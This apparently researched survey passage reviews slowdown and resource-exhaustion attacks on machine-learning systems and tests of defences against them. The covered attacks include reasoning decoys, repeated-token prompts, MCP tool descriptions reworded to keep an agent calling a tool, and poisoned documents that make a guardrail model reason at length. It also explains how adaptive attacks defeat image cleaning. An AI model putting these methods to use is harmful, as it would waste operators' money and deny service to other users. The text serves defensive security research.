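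Larger systems were harder to slow down. Spreading the model over four graphics cards instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and on eight cards an attack of the same strength no longer worked. Llama 3.1 8B, which ended its answers early and had a limit of 8,192 tokens in these tests, showed no delay. An attacker could send more requests to a larger system, but the cost would rise with the amount of memory to fill. Other users' traffic helps the attacker because it already fills part of the memory. In a replay of real traffic records, attacking at busy times cost 40 percent less.

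Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to check whether the timing signal exists in a working product. They passively observed a much larger Qwen3 model running on eight H20 processors per copy, and did not attack any public service. The estimator, retrained for this system, was right 77 percent of the time for a single copy. With no further training, its accuracy fell to 68 percent when the service alternated requests between two copies. This supports the claim that a customer can observe memory pressure from outside, but nobody has measured whether an attacker could fill the memory of such a system.

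### Chains of models and agents

Many applications pass an input through several models, and the output of an early one determines how much work the later ones do. A shop camera system might run a detector, then run a second model on each person detected. A picture that makes the detector report 100 people instead of 2 would multiply the second model's work by 50, although the detector takes no longer than usual.

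AESOP, an attack covered in the survey by Gu and colleagues, targets a chain of models by choosing the path through it that creates the most work. With the same inputs and permitted changes, it increased the number of operations 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for the best attack on a single model in the chain. Across five chains, the largest increase in running time was 419-fold with full access. With partial access, the largest increases were 58-fold in operations and 17-fold in running time.

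AESOP's developers also tested it on a more realistic system with batching, a queue of limited length and confidence thresholds that filter out doubtful results. Under attack, the system could not both keep all its data and maintain its speed. When it kept all the data, it completed 0.006 inputs per second instead of 0.578, or about one every three minutes. When it maintained its speed, it discarded 96.7 percent of its data. An operator who monitored only response times in the second case might conclude that the system had withstood the attack.

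Agents that call tools create longer chains, and the language model decides how long they get. *Beyond Max Tokens*, also described in the survey, concerns an attacker who offers a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. The attacker edits only the tool's description, searching for wording that keeps the agent calling the tool. Across six language models, the agents produced more than 60,000 tokens per task and still completed the tasks correctly. The cost per request rose by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times.

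An output cap does not prevent this, because the cap applies to each reply and the attack adds replies. The cost may also grow faster than the number of tokens written. If every call adds 1,200 tokens to the conversation, 50 calls add 60,000. But the model reads the earlier conversation again before each call, which comes to

$$1{,}200 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 49) \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

tokens if the server doesn't keep the stored results between calls. If it does keep them, they take up memory. In the *Beyond Max Tokens* experiments, the attack filled 35 to 74 percent of the KV cache. That would not block other users by itself, but a second or third such agent could fill the rest.

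The safety checks around a model are another shared component. According to the survey, *From Shield to Target* (2026) induces long reasoning in a guardrail, a model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. The attack multiplied the guardrail's tokens 13 to 63 times and its response time by up to 148 times. A single poisoned document could delay other agents that relied on the same guardrail. The operator's model may be fast and idle while users wait for the check.

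### Cameras with deadlines, and independent re-tests

The consequences of a delay are clearest in real-time camera systems. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. This step compares boxes with each other, so its work can grow with the square of their number. Several attacks alter an image so that the detector proposes thousands of phantom boxes.

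The whole system slows down much less than the increase in candidate boxes suggests. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that Groundswell, one of these attacks, raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, or 188-fold, while the total time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, or 2.7-fold. That would be too slow for a camera that delivers 30 pictures per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each, but fast enough for a system that allowed 100 milliseconds.

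EVADE, an independent re-test of slowdown attacks on object detectors by Monteuuis and colleagues, found less danger than the original papers. On a GPU, removing duplicate boxes never exceeded a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, even with as many boxes as the detectors can propose. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could propose enough boxes to reach a two-second limit, while YOLOv8 stayed under half a second. Attacks made for one version, size or training set of a detector did not carry over to others. The attacks did produce phantom boxes, with 152 to 300 boxes in the final output instead of about 6.

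Those boxes can still slow the next stage, which tracks objects from one picture to the next. The tracker keeps objects in memory when they disappear for a moment, so phantom objects accumulate. Under SlowTrack, the average number of objects in memory rose from 20.5 to 1,678. In a simulation that coupled the camera system to a driving program, SlowTrack caused a crash about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks. This is the strongest evidence in the survey that a slowdown can cause physical harm, but it comes from a simulator. The attack's developers have only preliminary results with real objects.

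A newer attack, TrackFlood, had less success. It targets detectors that no longer need to remove duplicates and overloads the tracker behind them. With pixel changes of up to 8 steps, it never caused a miss of the 33-millisecond deadline. Only changes of 32 steps, which are much easier to see, caused repeated misses. With one common tracker, the whole system became at most 1.3 times slower, because most of the total time is spent in the detector, which takes a fixed amount of time.

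Outside object detection, independent re-tests are rare. The survey mentions only isolated attempts. In one, the team that developed the weight-editing attack SkipSponge could not reproduce the original results for sponge examples. One failed attempt is weak evidence against those results, particularly because part of the effect depends on the hardware. Still, most of the large factors reported in this field were measured only by the people who designed the attacks.

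### Tests on live services

Shumailov and colleagues tried sponge examples on a commercial cloud translator in 2020. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. One millisecond is very short for a request sent over a network, so the baseline may have been an unusually fast response. In Shumailov and colleagues' own tests on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary input took 0.27 seconds, and 6 seconds would be about 22 times that. The 6-second response is more useful than the ratio, because it shows that an outsider could make a commercial service work for a long time on one short text.

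Two later tests were similar. Huang and colleagues sent their repeated-token prompts to a commercial Mixtral service, and Kumar and colleagues tried their decoy problems on commercial reasoning models. In all three cases, the researchers measured how much slower or more expensive their own requests became. They rightly did not test whether other customers had to wait, since a successful test would have harmed those customers. The evidence about other users therefore comes from private servers and simulations, where the researchers chose the number of graphics cards, the amount of ordinary traffic and the share of hostile requests.

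### Crime in the field

Researchers themselves ran the crafted-input attacks, from DeepSloth to Fill and Squeeze. It is unclear how often criminals use them. An operator might not recognise such an attack, because a request that makes a model reason for 20,000 tokens can look like a difficult question from an honest customer. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses these attacks.

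Criminals do run up large bills for AI computing, but by means other than slowdown attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published by Google on 2 November 2026, describes thieves who use stolen credentials to run language models on other companies' accounts. The bills came to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and underground markets have formed around the credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the highest losses at about a million dollars.

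These cases are theft of computing power rather than slowdown attacks. The thieves want to use the model's answers or sell access to them, and the model does the normal amount of work for each request. The cases are a useful comparison because they show what attackers with a financial motive do. Wang and colleagues assume a price of $1.50 per million output tokens. At that price, a decoy that adds 7,000 reasoning tokens costs the victim about one cent, so causing a loss of $100,000 would take about 9.5 million attacked requests. With a model 40 times as expensive, it would still take about 240,000. A thief with a stolen password can cause the same loss in a day and also has access to sell. An attacker who uses crafted inputs gains nothing directly, which leaves motives such as sabotage, extortion or harming a competitor.

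### Official classifications

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers excessive use that leads to slow or unavailable service, financial loss or the copying of a model. An earlier edition had a narrower entry for denial of service. The survey by Gu and colleagues treats the newer entry as official recognition of attacks such as *Beyond Max Tokens*.

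The NIST taxonomy's availability breakdown category is narrower than unbounded consumption because it requires that other people lose timely access. Fill and Squeeze fits both categories, since ordinary users waited for minutes. A decoy that makes one company's reasoning model ten times as expensive to run, on servers with plenty of spare capacity, is unbounded consumption but not an availability breakdown.

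## Tests of defences

An operator can retrain the model or clean the inputs to try to make attacked inputs quick to process again, or can limit how much compute demanding inputs get. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly against existing attacks. Such tests favour the defence, because a real attacker may learn about it and optimise against it, which is called an adaptive attack.

### Retraining the model

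Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data to teach the model to withstand them. Hong and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained the network without exits on images attacked with PGD, then added the exits and trained those on attacked images too. The table shows efficacy, then accuracy. PGD-avg attacks accuracy at all the exits.

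| Exits trained on | No attack | PGD-avg | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only (undefended) | 0.77 / 89% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.01 / 13% |
| PGD images | 0.61 / 72% | 0.64 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |
| DeepSloth images | 0.74 / 72% | 0.82 / 14% | 0.44 / 67% |
| Both | 0.61 / 73% | 0.63 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |

The defended networks kept part of their savings under DeepSloth, with an efficacy of 0.32 to 0.44 across all the versions tested, but they lost 16 or 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Training the exits on PGD images also raised the compute used on the average ordinary image from about 27 to 43 percent of the full amount, assuming evenly spaced exits. The defended network would use less total compute than the undefended one only if more than about 35 percent of all images were attacked.

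Training the exits on DeepSloth images lowered that share to about 7 percent, but the network's accuracy under the PGD-avg attack was 14 percent, compared with 23 percent for the network trained on PGD images.

DeepSloth also became harder to notice, because the defended networks were almost as accurate under attack as without it. Hong and colleagues presumably crafted the attack images on each defended network, which would make this an adaptive test.

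Coalson and colleagues had less success with language models. They trained ALBERT models with a patience criterion, attacking a fifth of the texts in each batch with either A2T or the gradient-based version of WAFFLE. With a patience of 6, the trained models scored 0.04 for efficacy on ordinary text, the same as a 12-layer model that never exits early. They kept their accuracy on ordinary text, at 78 to 81 percent on RTE and 92 percent on SST-2. Attacks could not slow them down because early exits no longer saved any computation.

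Lowering the patience to 2 barely helped on SST-2. On RTE, the model trained on WAFFLE texts reached an efficacy of 0.65 and kept it under attack, but its accuracy was only 53 percent on a two-class task. Attacks did not change that accuracy at all, so the model had probably learned to give nearly every text the same answer.

According to Gu and colleagues, Varma and colleagues reported a better result on multi-exit BERT in 2024. They fine-tuned the model on texts with about 20 percent of the words swapped at random or replaced with synonyms. Before this training, SlowBERT had pushed the average exit to layer 11.49 of 12. Afterwards, attacked texts exited at layer 6.1 to 6.4, no later than ordinary texts normally did. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 points, depending on the dataset.

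Both results may reflect the same trade-off. A model can exit early under attack only by accepting an answer from an early classifier, and early classifiers are wrong more often than the last one. The models of Coalson and colleagues mostly kept their accuracy but lost their early exits, while Varma and colleagues' model still exited early but lost accuracy. The training texts probably matter too. Texts crafted to make the prediction at every exit uncertain are harder to learn from than texts with random word changes, and may have left the early classifiers giving different answers. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams also used different attacks and exit designs, and neither tried the other's training method.

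An operator willing to lose 8 to 18 points of accuracy could probably run a smaller model without early exits, so an attacker would have no compute savings to remove.

Adversarial training seems to suit object detectors better. Gu and colleagues describe a method that raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Jetson computer. Phantom boxes are errors as well as extra work, so a detector that learns to ignore them probably becomes both more accurate and faster.

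### Cleaning the input

Coalson and colleagues also tried to repair attacked texts before the model read them. They asked ChatGPT to fix 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. On MNLI, the average exit layer fell from 11.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent. On QQP, the average exit layer fell from 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56 to 80 percent.

Correcting the same texts with Grammarly, a grammar checker, barely changed the slowdown. This is further evidence that bad grammar alone does not cause it, although the checker may have missed some errors.

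Rewriting a text takes longer than running the model it protects, as Coalson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an operator could do it in-house with a model such as Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B has about 118 times as many parameters as BERT and would have to read each text and then rewrite it, so it would do more than 200 times BERT's arithmetic to help avoid about half of BERT's arithmetic. The experiment did not test ordinary texts, whose meaning a rewrite might change, or an attacker who expected the rewrite.

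For images, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DefQ*, proposed a defence that fits into ordinary JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers, one for each spatial frequency, from smooth shading to fine detail. It then rounds each number $F$ to a multiple of a step $Q$:

$$F' = Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

With a step of 40, both 125 and 130 round to 120, so a perturbation that changed one to the other disappears. Qiu and colleagues compared clean images with DeepSloth images, found that the attack changed the middle frequencies most, and used this comparison to set steps between 20 and 60. They tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each table cell gives efficacy, then accuracy.

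| Network | Clean | Clean, with DefQ | DeepSloth | DeepSloth, with DefQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.78 / 84% | 0.76 / 82% | 0.02 / 13% | 0.53 / 72% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.56 / 80% | 0.54 / 77% | 0.00 / 21% | 0.44 / 69% |
| MobileNet | 0.82 / 78% | 0.81 / 76% | 0.01 / 21% | 0.55 / 67% |

DefQ lowered accuracy for ordinary users by 2 or 3 points and restored about two thirds or more of the lost efficacy. It helped less with very early exits, which matter most when a small device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. On VGG-16, 55 percent of clean images left at one of the first three exits. DeepSloth reduced this to zero, and DefQ brought it back up to 26 percent.

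Gu and colleagues summarise DefQ as restoring early-exit rates to at least 85 percent on three networks. In the paper, that figure applies only to VGG-16 and counts images that left at any of the first ten of 14 exits.

DefQ also assumes that the camera is trustworthy and that the attacker alters the scene, the lens or the image before the rounding. An attacker who has compromised the camera, as in the DeepSloth scenario, could add the perturbation afterwards.

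Qiu and colleagues argued that an attacker could not optimise through the rounding step because it has no useful gradient. They knew that backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) offers a way around this. The attacker applies the real rounding in the forward pass but treats rounding as leaving values unchanged when computing gradients. They expected other techniques to stop BPDA too, but did not test this. Rounding can also enlarge a change. For example, rounding to the nearest multiple of 40 turns 138 into 120 and 142 into 160, so an attacker who knows the step sizes can look for values near a rounding boundary.

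Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested 12 ways of cleaning images against GateDrain, their attack that makes a device send images to the cloud. The 12 were JPEG compression at three qualities, three reductions in colour precision, three levels of random noise, a smoothing filter, random resizing, and a combination of smoothing and reduced precision. Against the original attack, the best method lowered the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9 to 85.6 percent. The researchers then adapted the attack to the cleaning, using BPDA for rounding and filtering and averaging over several random draws for noise and resizing. The share rose to at least 99.8 percent in all 12 cases.

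The cleaning also lowered on-device accuracy for ordinary images by up to 6.1 points and sent up to 7.5 percentage points more of them to the cloud.

The result doesn't directly refute Qiu and colleagues' expectation, because DefQ was not among the 12 methods and GateDrain attacks the choice between two models, not a network with many exits. It still casts doubt on that expectation, because standard JPEG uses the same kind of rounding as DefQ with different steps, and BPDA would work on DefQ in the same way.

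*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks on accuracy, in tests on full-size web pages that an AI agent reads as images. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent was 40 percent accurate against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3 percent accurate against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 percent.

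Gu and colleagues describe another promising result. In EVADE, the independent re-test of attacks on object detectors, a general-purpose image cleaner cut the final number of boxes from between 152 and 300 to the normal 5 under all four attacks. However, the re-test counted boxes rather than measuring time, and the cleaner still lacks an adaptive test because the attackers did not know about it.

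### Flagging suspicious users

After adversarial training gave disappointing results, Hong and colleagues suggested, but did not test, flagging users whose inputs continue past the early exits more often than the images used to calibrate the network.

Monitoring how often each user's images go to the cloud should work against a careless attacker. In the GateDrain system, an ordinary user's images go there about 46 percent of the time. If images were independent, the chance of 20 in a row going there would be about 2 in 10 million, so a user who attacked every image would soon stand out. But an honest user whose camera works in fog or poor light would also stand out.

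An attacker can also spread the attack over many accounts. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues simulated 250 hostile accounts that each sent one image per second. Only 10 percent of each account's images went to the cloud, a smaller share than for an honest account, but together the accounts sent the cloud 25 images per second, about two thirds of its capacity. A check on each user's share of hard images would flag none of these accounts, but a check on total traffic might detect the attack, which raised traffic from 50 to 275 requests per second.

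Defences for language models have similar problems. According to Gu and colleagues, ReasoningBomb's puzzles evaded a prompt detector 99.8 percent of the time, an output detector 98.7 percent, and a detector that examined both 98.4 percent. The puzzles look like ordinary puzzles, and the long answers they produce look like long answers to any hard question. Gu and colleagues note that these figures apply only to the detectors tested.

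Slowdown attacks are easier to detect when the operator knows how much work an input should take. The token-count check for FragToken works because the operator can compute exactly how many tokens an answer needs. Excess reasoning is harder to detect because nobody knows in advance how many reasoning steps a question needs.

### Limits on output and reasoning

An output cap is the simplest limit, and the only one that most length attacks cannot exceed. If the serving software enforces the cap, even an attacker who has flipped bits in the model's weights to suppress the end-of-sequence token cannot exceed it.

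Methods that only encourage short reasoning, which Gu and colleagues distinguish from hard limits, are weaker defences. Telling a model to reason concisely cut response length by about 48 percent in one study, but a hostile user can contradict or remove the instruction. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights to shorten its reasoning, reduced the average length on school mathematics from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percent. But it sets no maximum length, and nobody has tested it against an attack that tries to lengthen the reasoning again.

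PD3F estimates how much of the server each request will use, schedules requests accordingly, and stops answers early if they seem to be running on too long. Gu and colleagues report that it raised the number of users a server could handle under attack by up to 500 percent across six models. They list no adaptive attack against it. An attacker might try to make a long answer look useful, since the stopping rule depends on judging which answers are excessive.

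A cap low enough to stop an attack can also cut off answers to legitimate questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests of ten models, ReasoningBomb produced about 18,800 tokens on average and competition mathematics problems about 11,900. A cap of 12,000 would shorten the average attack by about a third, but would probably cut off a large share of the mathematics answers. When a reasoning model is cut off before it answers, the user gets nothing and the operator still pays for 12,000 tokens. The same cap would not stop OverThink, because its decoys add only about 7,000 tokens. An operator can set different caps for different tasks, but the questions put to a general assistant have no natural upper limit on difficulty.

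### Where a cap has to sit

A cap protects a stage only if it limits the work that enters the stage. In text generation, capping the number of output tokens also caps the work of generating them, because each token needs its own pass, but it does not cap the work of processing the prompt.

A limit on the number of boxes in an object detector reduces the work of removing duplicates only if it applies before that step. Removing duplicates among 19,000 candidate boxes could take about 180 million comparisons. Keeping only the best 1,000 candidates beforehand cuts this to at most half a million. Keeping only ten boxes afterwards reduces work only in later stages. In EVADE, lowering the limit on final boxes from 300 to 10 cut their number under attack to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues point out that this limit applies after duplicate removal, so the result does not show that the detector ran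 any faster. A limit of ten would also discard real objects in a busy street.

TrackShield defends the object tracker that SlowTrack overloads. It limits the number of objects entering each of the tracker's three matching steps to the 99th percentile of ordinary traffic. These caps alone cut the tracker's time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson computer. The caps do not limit work done before matching. With a tracker that also compares the appearance of every detected object before matching, the tracking stage took 10.94 seconds under attack, including 10.85 seconds for the unprotected comparison. The researchers reused existing attack images rather than optimising new ones against the caps.

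*TrackFlood* (2026) tests a similar cap between the detector and the tracker, with an extra limit for each region of the picture because an attacker could otherwise scatter phantom objects. The cap reduced the slowdown of the whole system from 1.08–1.17 times to 1.01–1.03 times, but it let through only 42 to 67 percent of the detections in ordinary images. For most cameras, losing that many detections is worse than a delay of at most 17 percent. The cap also applies to each frame separately, so phantom objects can still build up in the tracker's memory. With 50 admitted per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could hold about 1,500. The test did not include an attack adapted to the cap.

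### Admission control for a shared server

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues also tested a defence that lets GateDrain fool the device but limits how many images reach the cloud. If the cloud refuses an image, the device returns the less accurate answer it has already computed.

The defence, Bounded Escalation, gives each account a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. Over $W$ seconds, an account with a bucket of size $B$ and a refill rate $R$ can send at most

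$$N \le B + R\,W$$

images to the cloud. With the values they chose, 5 and 0.69 per second, this is 46 images a minute. Ten accounts can send ten times as many, so the limit per account does not restrain an attacker who has plenty of accounts. Two further rules protect customers who log in. The server reserves half of its queue for them and always processes their images first. An optional global bucket limits all anonymous accounts together to about 15 images per second, plus a small initial burst.

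The table shows simulated results with 250 hostile accounts. The delays are for the slowest 1 percent of cloud requests.

| Defence | Delay, logged-in users | Delay, all honest users | Honest anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per account only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Logged-in users first | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
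| The same, with global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Putting logged-in users first protects them almost completely but makes honest anonymous users wait even longer than with no defence. Only the global bucket cuts the delay for everyone, by refusing more than half of the honest anonymous requests. This lowers the estimated accuracy across all honest users from 89.7 to 85.5 percent, because many of them get the device's answer.

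A short calculation explains the refusals. Honest anonymous users send the cloud about 6 images per second and the attacker sends 25. The bucket lets through 14.95 of these 31 without distinguishing between them, so the share refused is

$$1 - \frac{14.95}{6 + 25} = 52\%.$$

The same formula gives 74 percent for a limit of 8 per second and 16 percent for 26 per second, close to the simulated values. With a limit of 32 per second, the server refused only 3 percent of honest anonymous requests, but the delay for the slowest 1 percent of honest users rose back to about 1.5 seconds. No setting gives anonymous users both short delays and few refusals, because the attacker and the honest users together request more than the server can give them.

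A global limit alone did nearly as well at 14.95 images per second, with a delay of 94 milliseconds and the same share of refusals. The priority rule matters when the global limit is looser, because it keeps delays short for logged-in users whatever happens to other users.

This is one of the few defences that its designers tested against attackers who knew about it. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues varied the number of hostile accounts up to 2,500, set their sending rates just above or below the refill rate, and had them attack in bursts. Logged-in users' delays stayed below 90 milliseconds, but the defence refused 20 to 52 percent of honest anonymous requests. The researchers did not let the attacker optimise images, accounts and timing together, and assumed that no attacker could log in.

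Even without an attack, the defence refused about 1.2 percent of honest requests and raised the delay for the slowest 1 percent of honest users from 166 to 217 milliseconds.

### Switching speculation off

A server that uses speculative decoding can always fall back to generating text with the full model alone. With five drafts that each take 5 percent of a full pass, drafting saves time only if the mean accepted length exceeds 1.25 tokens. The server already counts the drafts it accepts, so it could track this mean for each request and stop drafting when the mean falls below the threshold.

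Switching to plain decoding when drafting makes a request slower would not slow honest users, but it would restore little speed. Jones and colleagues cut EAGLE-3 from 2.78 to 0.96 times the speed of plain decoding. The switch would bring the speed back only to 1, so a request would still take 2.78 times as long as before the attack, instead of 2.9 times. If an attack leaves drafting slightly faster than plain decoding, the switch would do nothing.

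The operator should also make this decision separately for each request. If one switch controlled the whole server, an attacker could remove the speed-up for everyone by sending enough bad requests. Gu and colleagues' table of defences includes none designed for speculative decoding.

### Hiding response times

SlowBERT relies on response times to find the layer at which a text exits. An operator could hide the exit layer by making every answer take as long as one from the last layer, but this would lose all the speed gained by exiting early.

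A compromise is to round response times up to a few fixed values. In the worked example of efficacy, 40 percent of inputs leave the network after a quarter of the compute, 30 percent after half, 20 percent after three quarters and the rest at the end, so the average answer takes 0.5 of the full time. If the operator releases answers only at the halfway point or at the end, the average rises to 0.65, and the attacker learns only whether the input left in the first or second half of the network.

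The operator can delay an answer without doing more computation, which still saves energy and frees the processor to serve someone else. The delay is enough to hide the early exit from an outside customer. A cloud provider who can watch the processor might notice that it is idle, and hiding the exit from the provider would take dummy work, which would use up the savings.

Random delays are weaker protection, because an attacker can average them out. Suppose neighbouring exits differ by 0.26 milliseconds, the smallest gap measured on a graphics card in *Weaponizing the Exit*, and the operator adds a random delay with a spread of 1 millisecond. Averaging 100 repeated queries reduces the spread to 0.1 milliseconds, which is enough to separate most exits. The attack would still be possible, but SlowBERT would need about 7,000 queries for a text instead of about 72.

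Choosing exits at random would not stop DeepSloth, because it flattens the output at every exit, so no exit is confident. None of these measures affects an input crafted on a substitute model, because that attacker never measures the victim's response time.

### Whether a limit beats a detector

Gu and colleagues argue that limits are better than detectors because limits leave an attacker nothing to evade. An attacker can search for inputs that a detector misclassifies, so the detector gets worse as attackers adapt. A limit does not classify inputs. It harms honest inputs that exceed it, but Gu and colleagues argue that the amount of harm depends on the threshold the operator chose and not on how hard the attacker tries.

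This argument is strong for a cap on a single request, because no prompt can make a model write more tokens than the serving software allows. The adaptive attacks on image cleaning also show that a defence can fail quickly when it depends on recognising or removing the perturbation.

The argument is weaker for a limit that many users share. By the formula above, doubling the hostile traffic in the GateDrain simulation to 50 images per second would raise the fraction of honest requests refused from 52 to 73 percent. The attacker cannot evade the limit, but can use it to shut out other users. Gu and colleagues mention the related risk that an attacker can deliberately cause refusals in systems that decline to answer when they cannot verify that a prediction is safe.

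An attacker can also stay within every limit. OverThink's decoys fit under most output caps, and an agent can make 50 tool calls while keeping each reply short. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that capping each stage separately does not guarantee a limit on the whole system. That would require a single budget covering every model and tool a request uses. They found no defence that anyone had tested in this way.

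Limits and detectors also suit different systems. A road camera rarely needs to track hundreds of objects, so a generous cap on objects affects few legitimate images. Detectors are more useful where legitimate requests vary widely in the compute they need, as they do with reasoning models. Detectors can also do less harm if the operator serves flagged requests later or with a smaller model instead of refusing them, since a legitimate user flagged by mistake then loses some time or quality rather than the whole answer.

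TrackShield, the best tested of these defences on a complete camera system, combines fixed caps with a monitor that watches for unusual numbers of objects, then blocks new tracks and deletes suspicious ones. The caps cut the tracker's time to 12.6 milliseconds, and the monitor cut it to 6.3. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 percent. The harm to ordinary tracking depended on the monitor's sensitivity. The tracking score fell by about one point at a cautious setting and from 57 to 15 at the most aggressive one.
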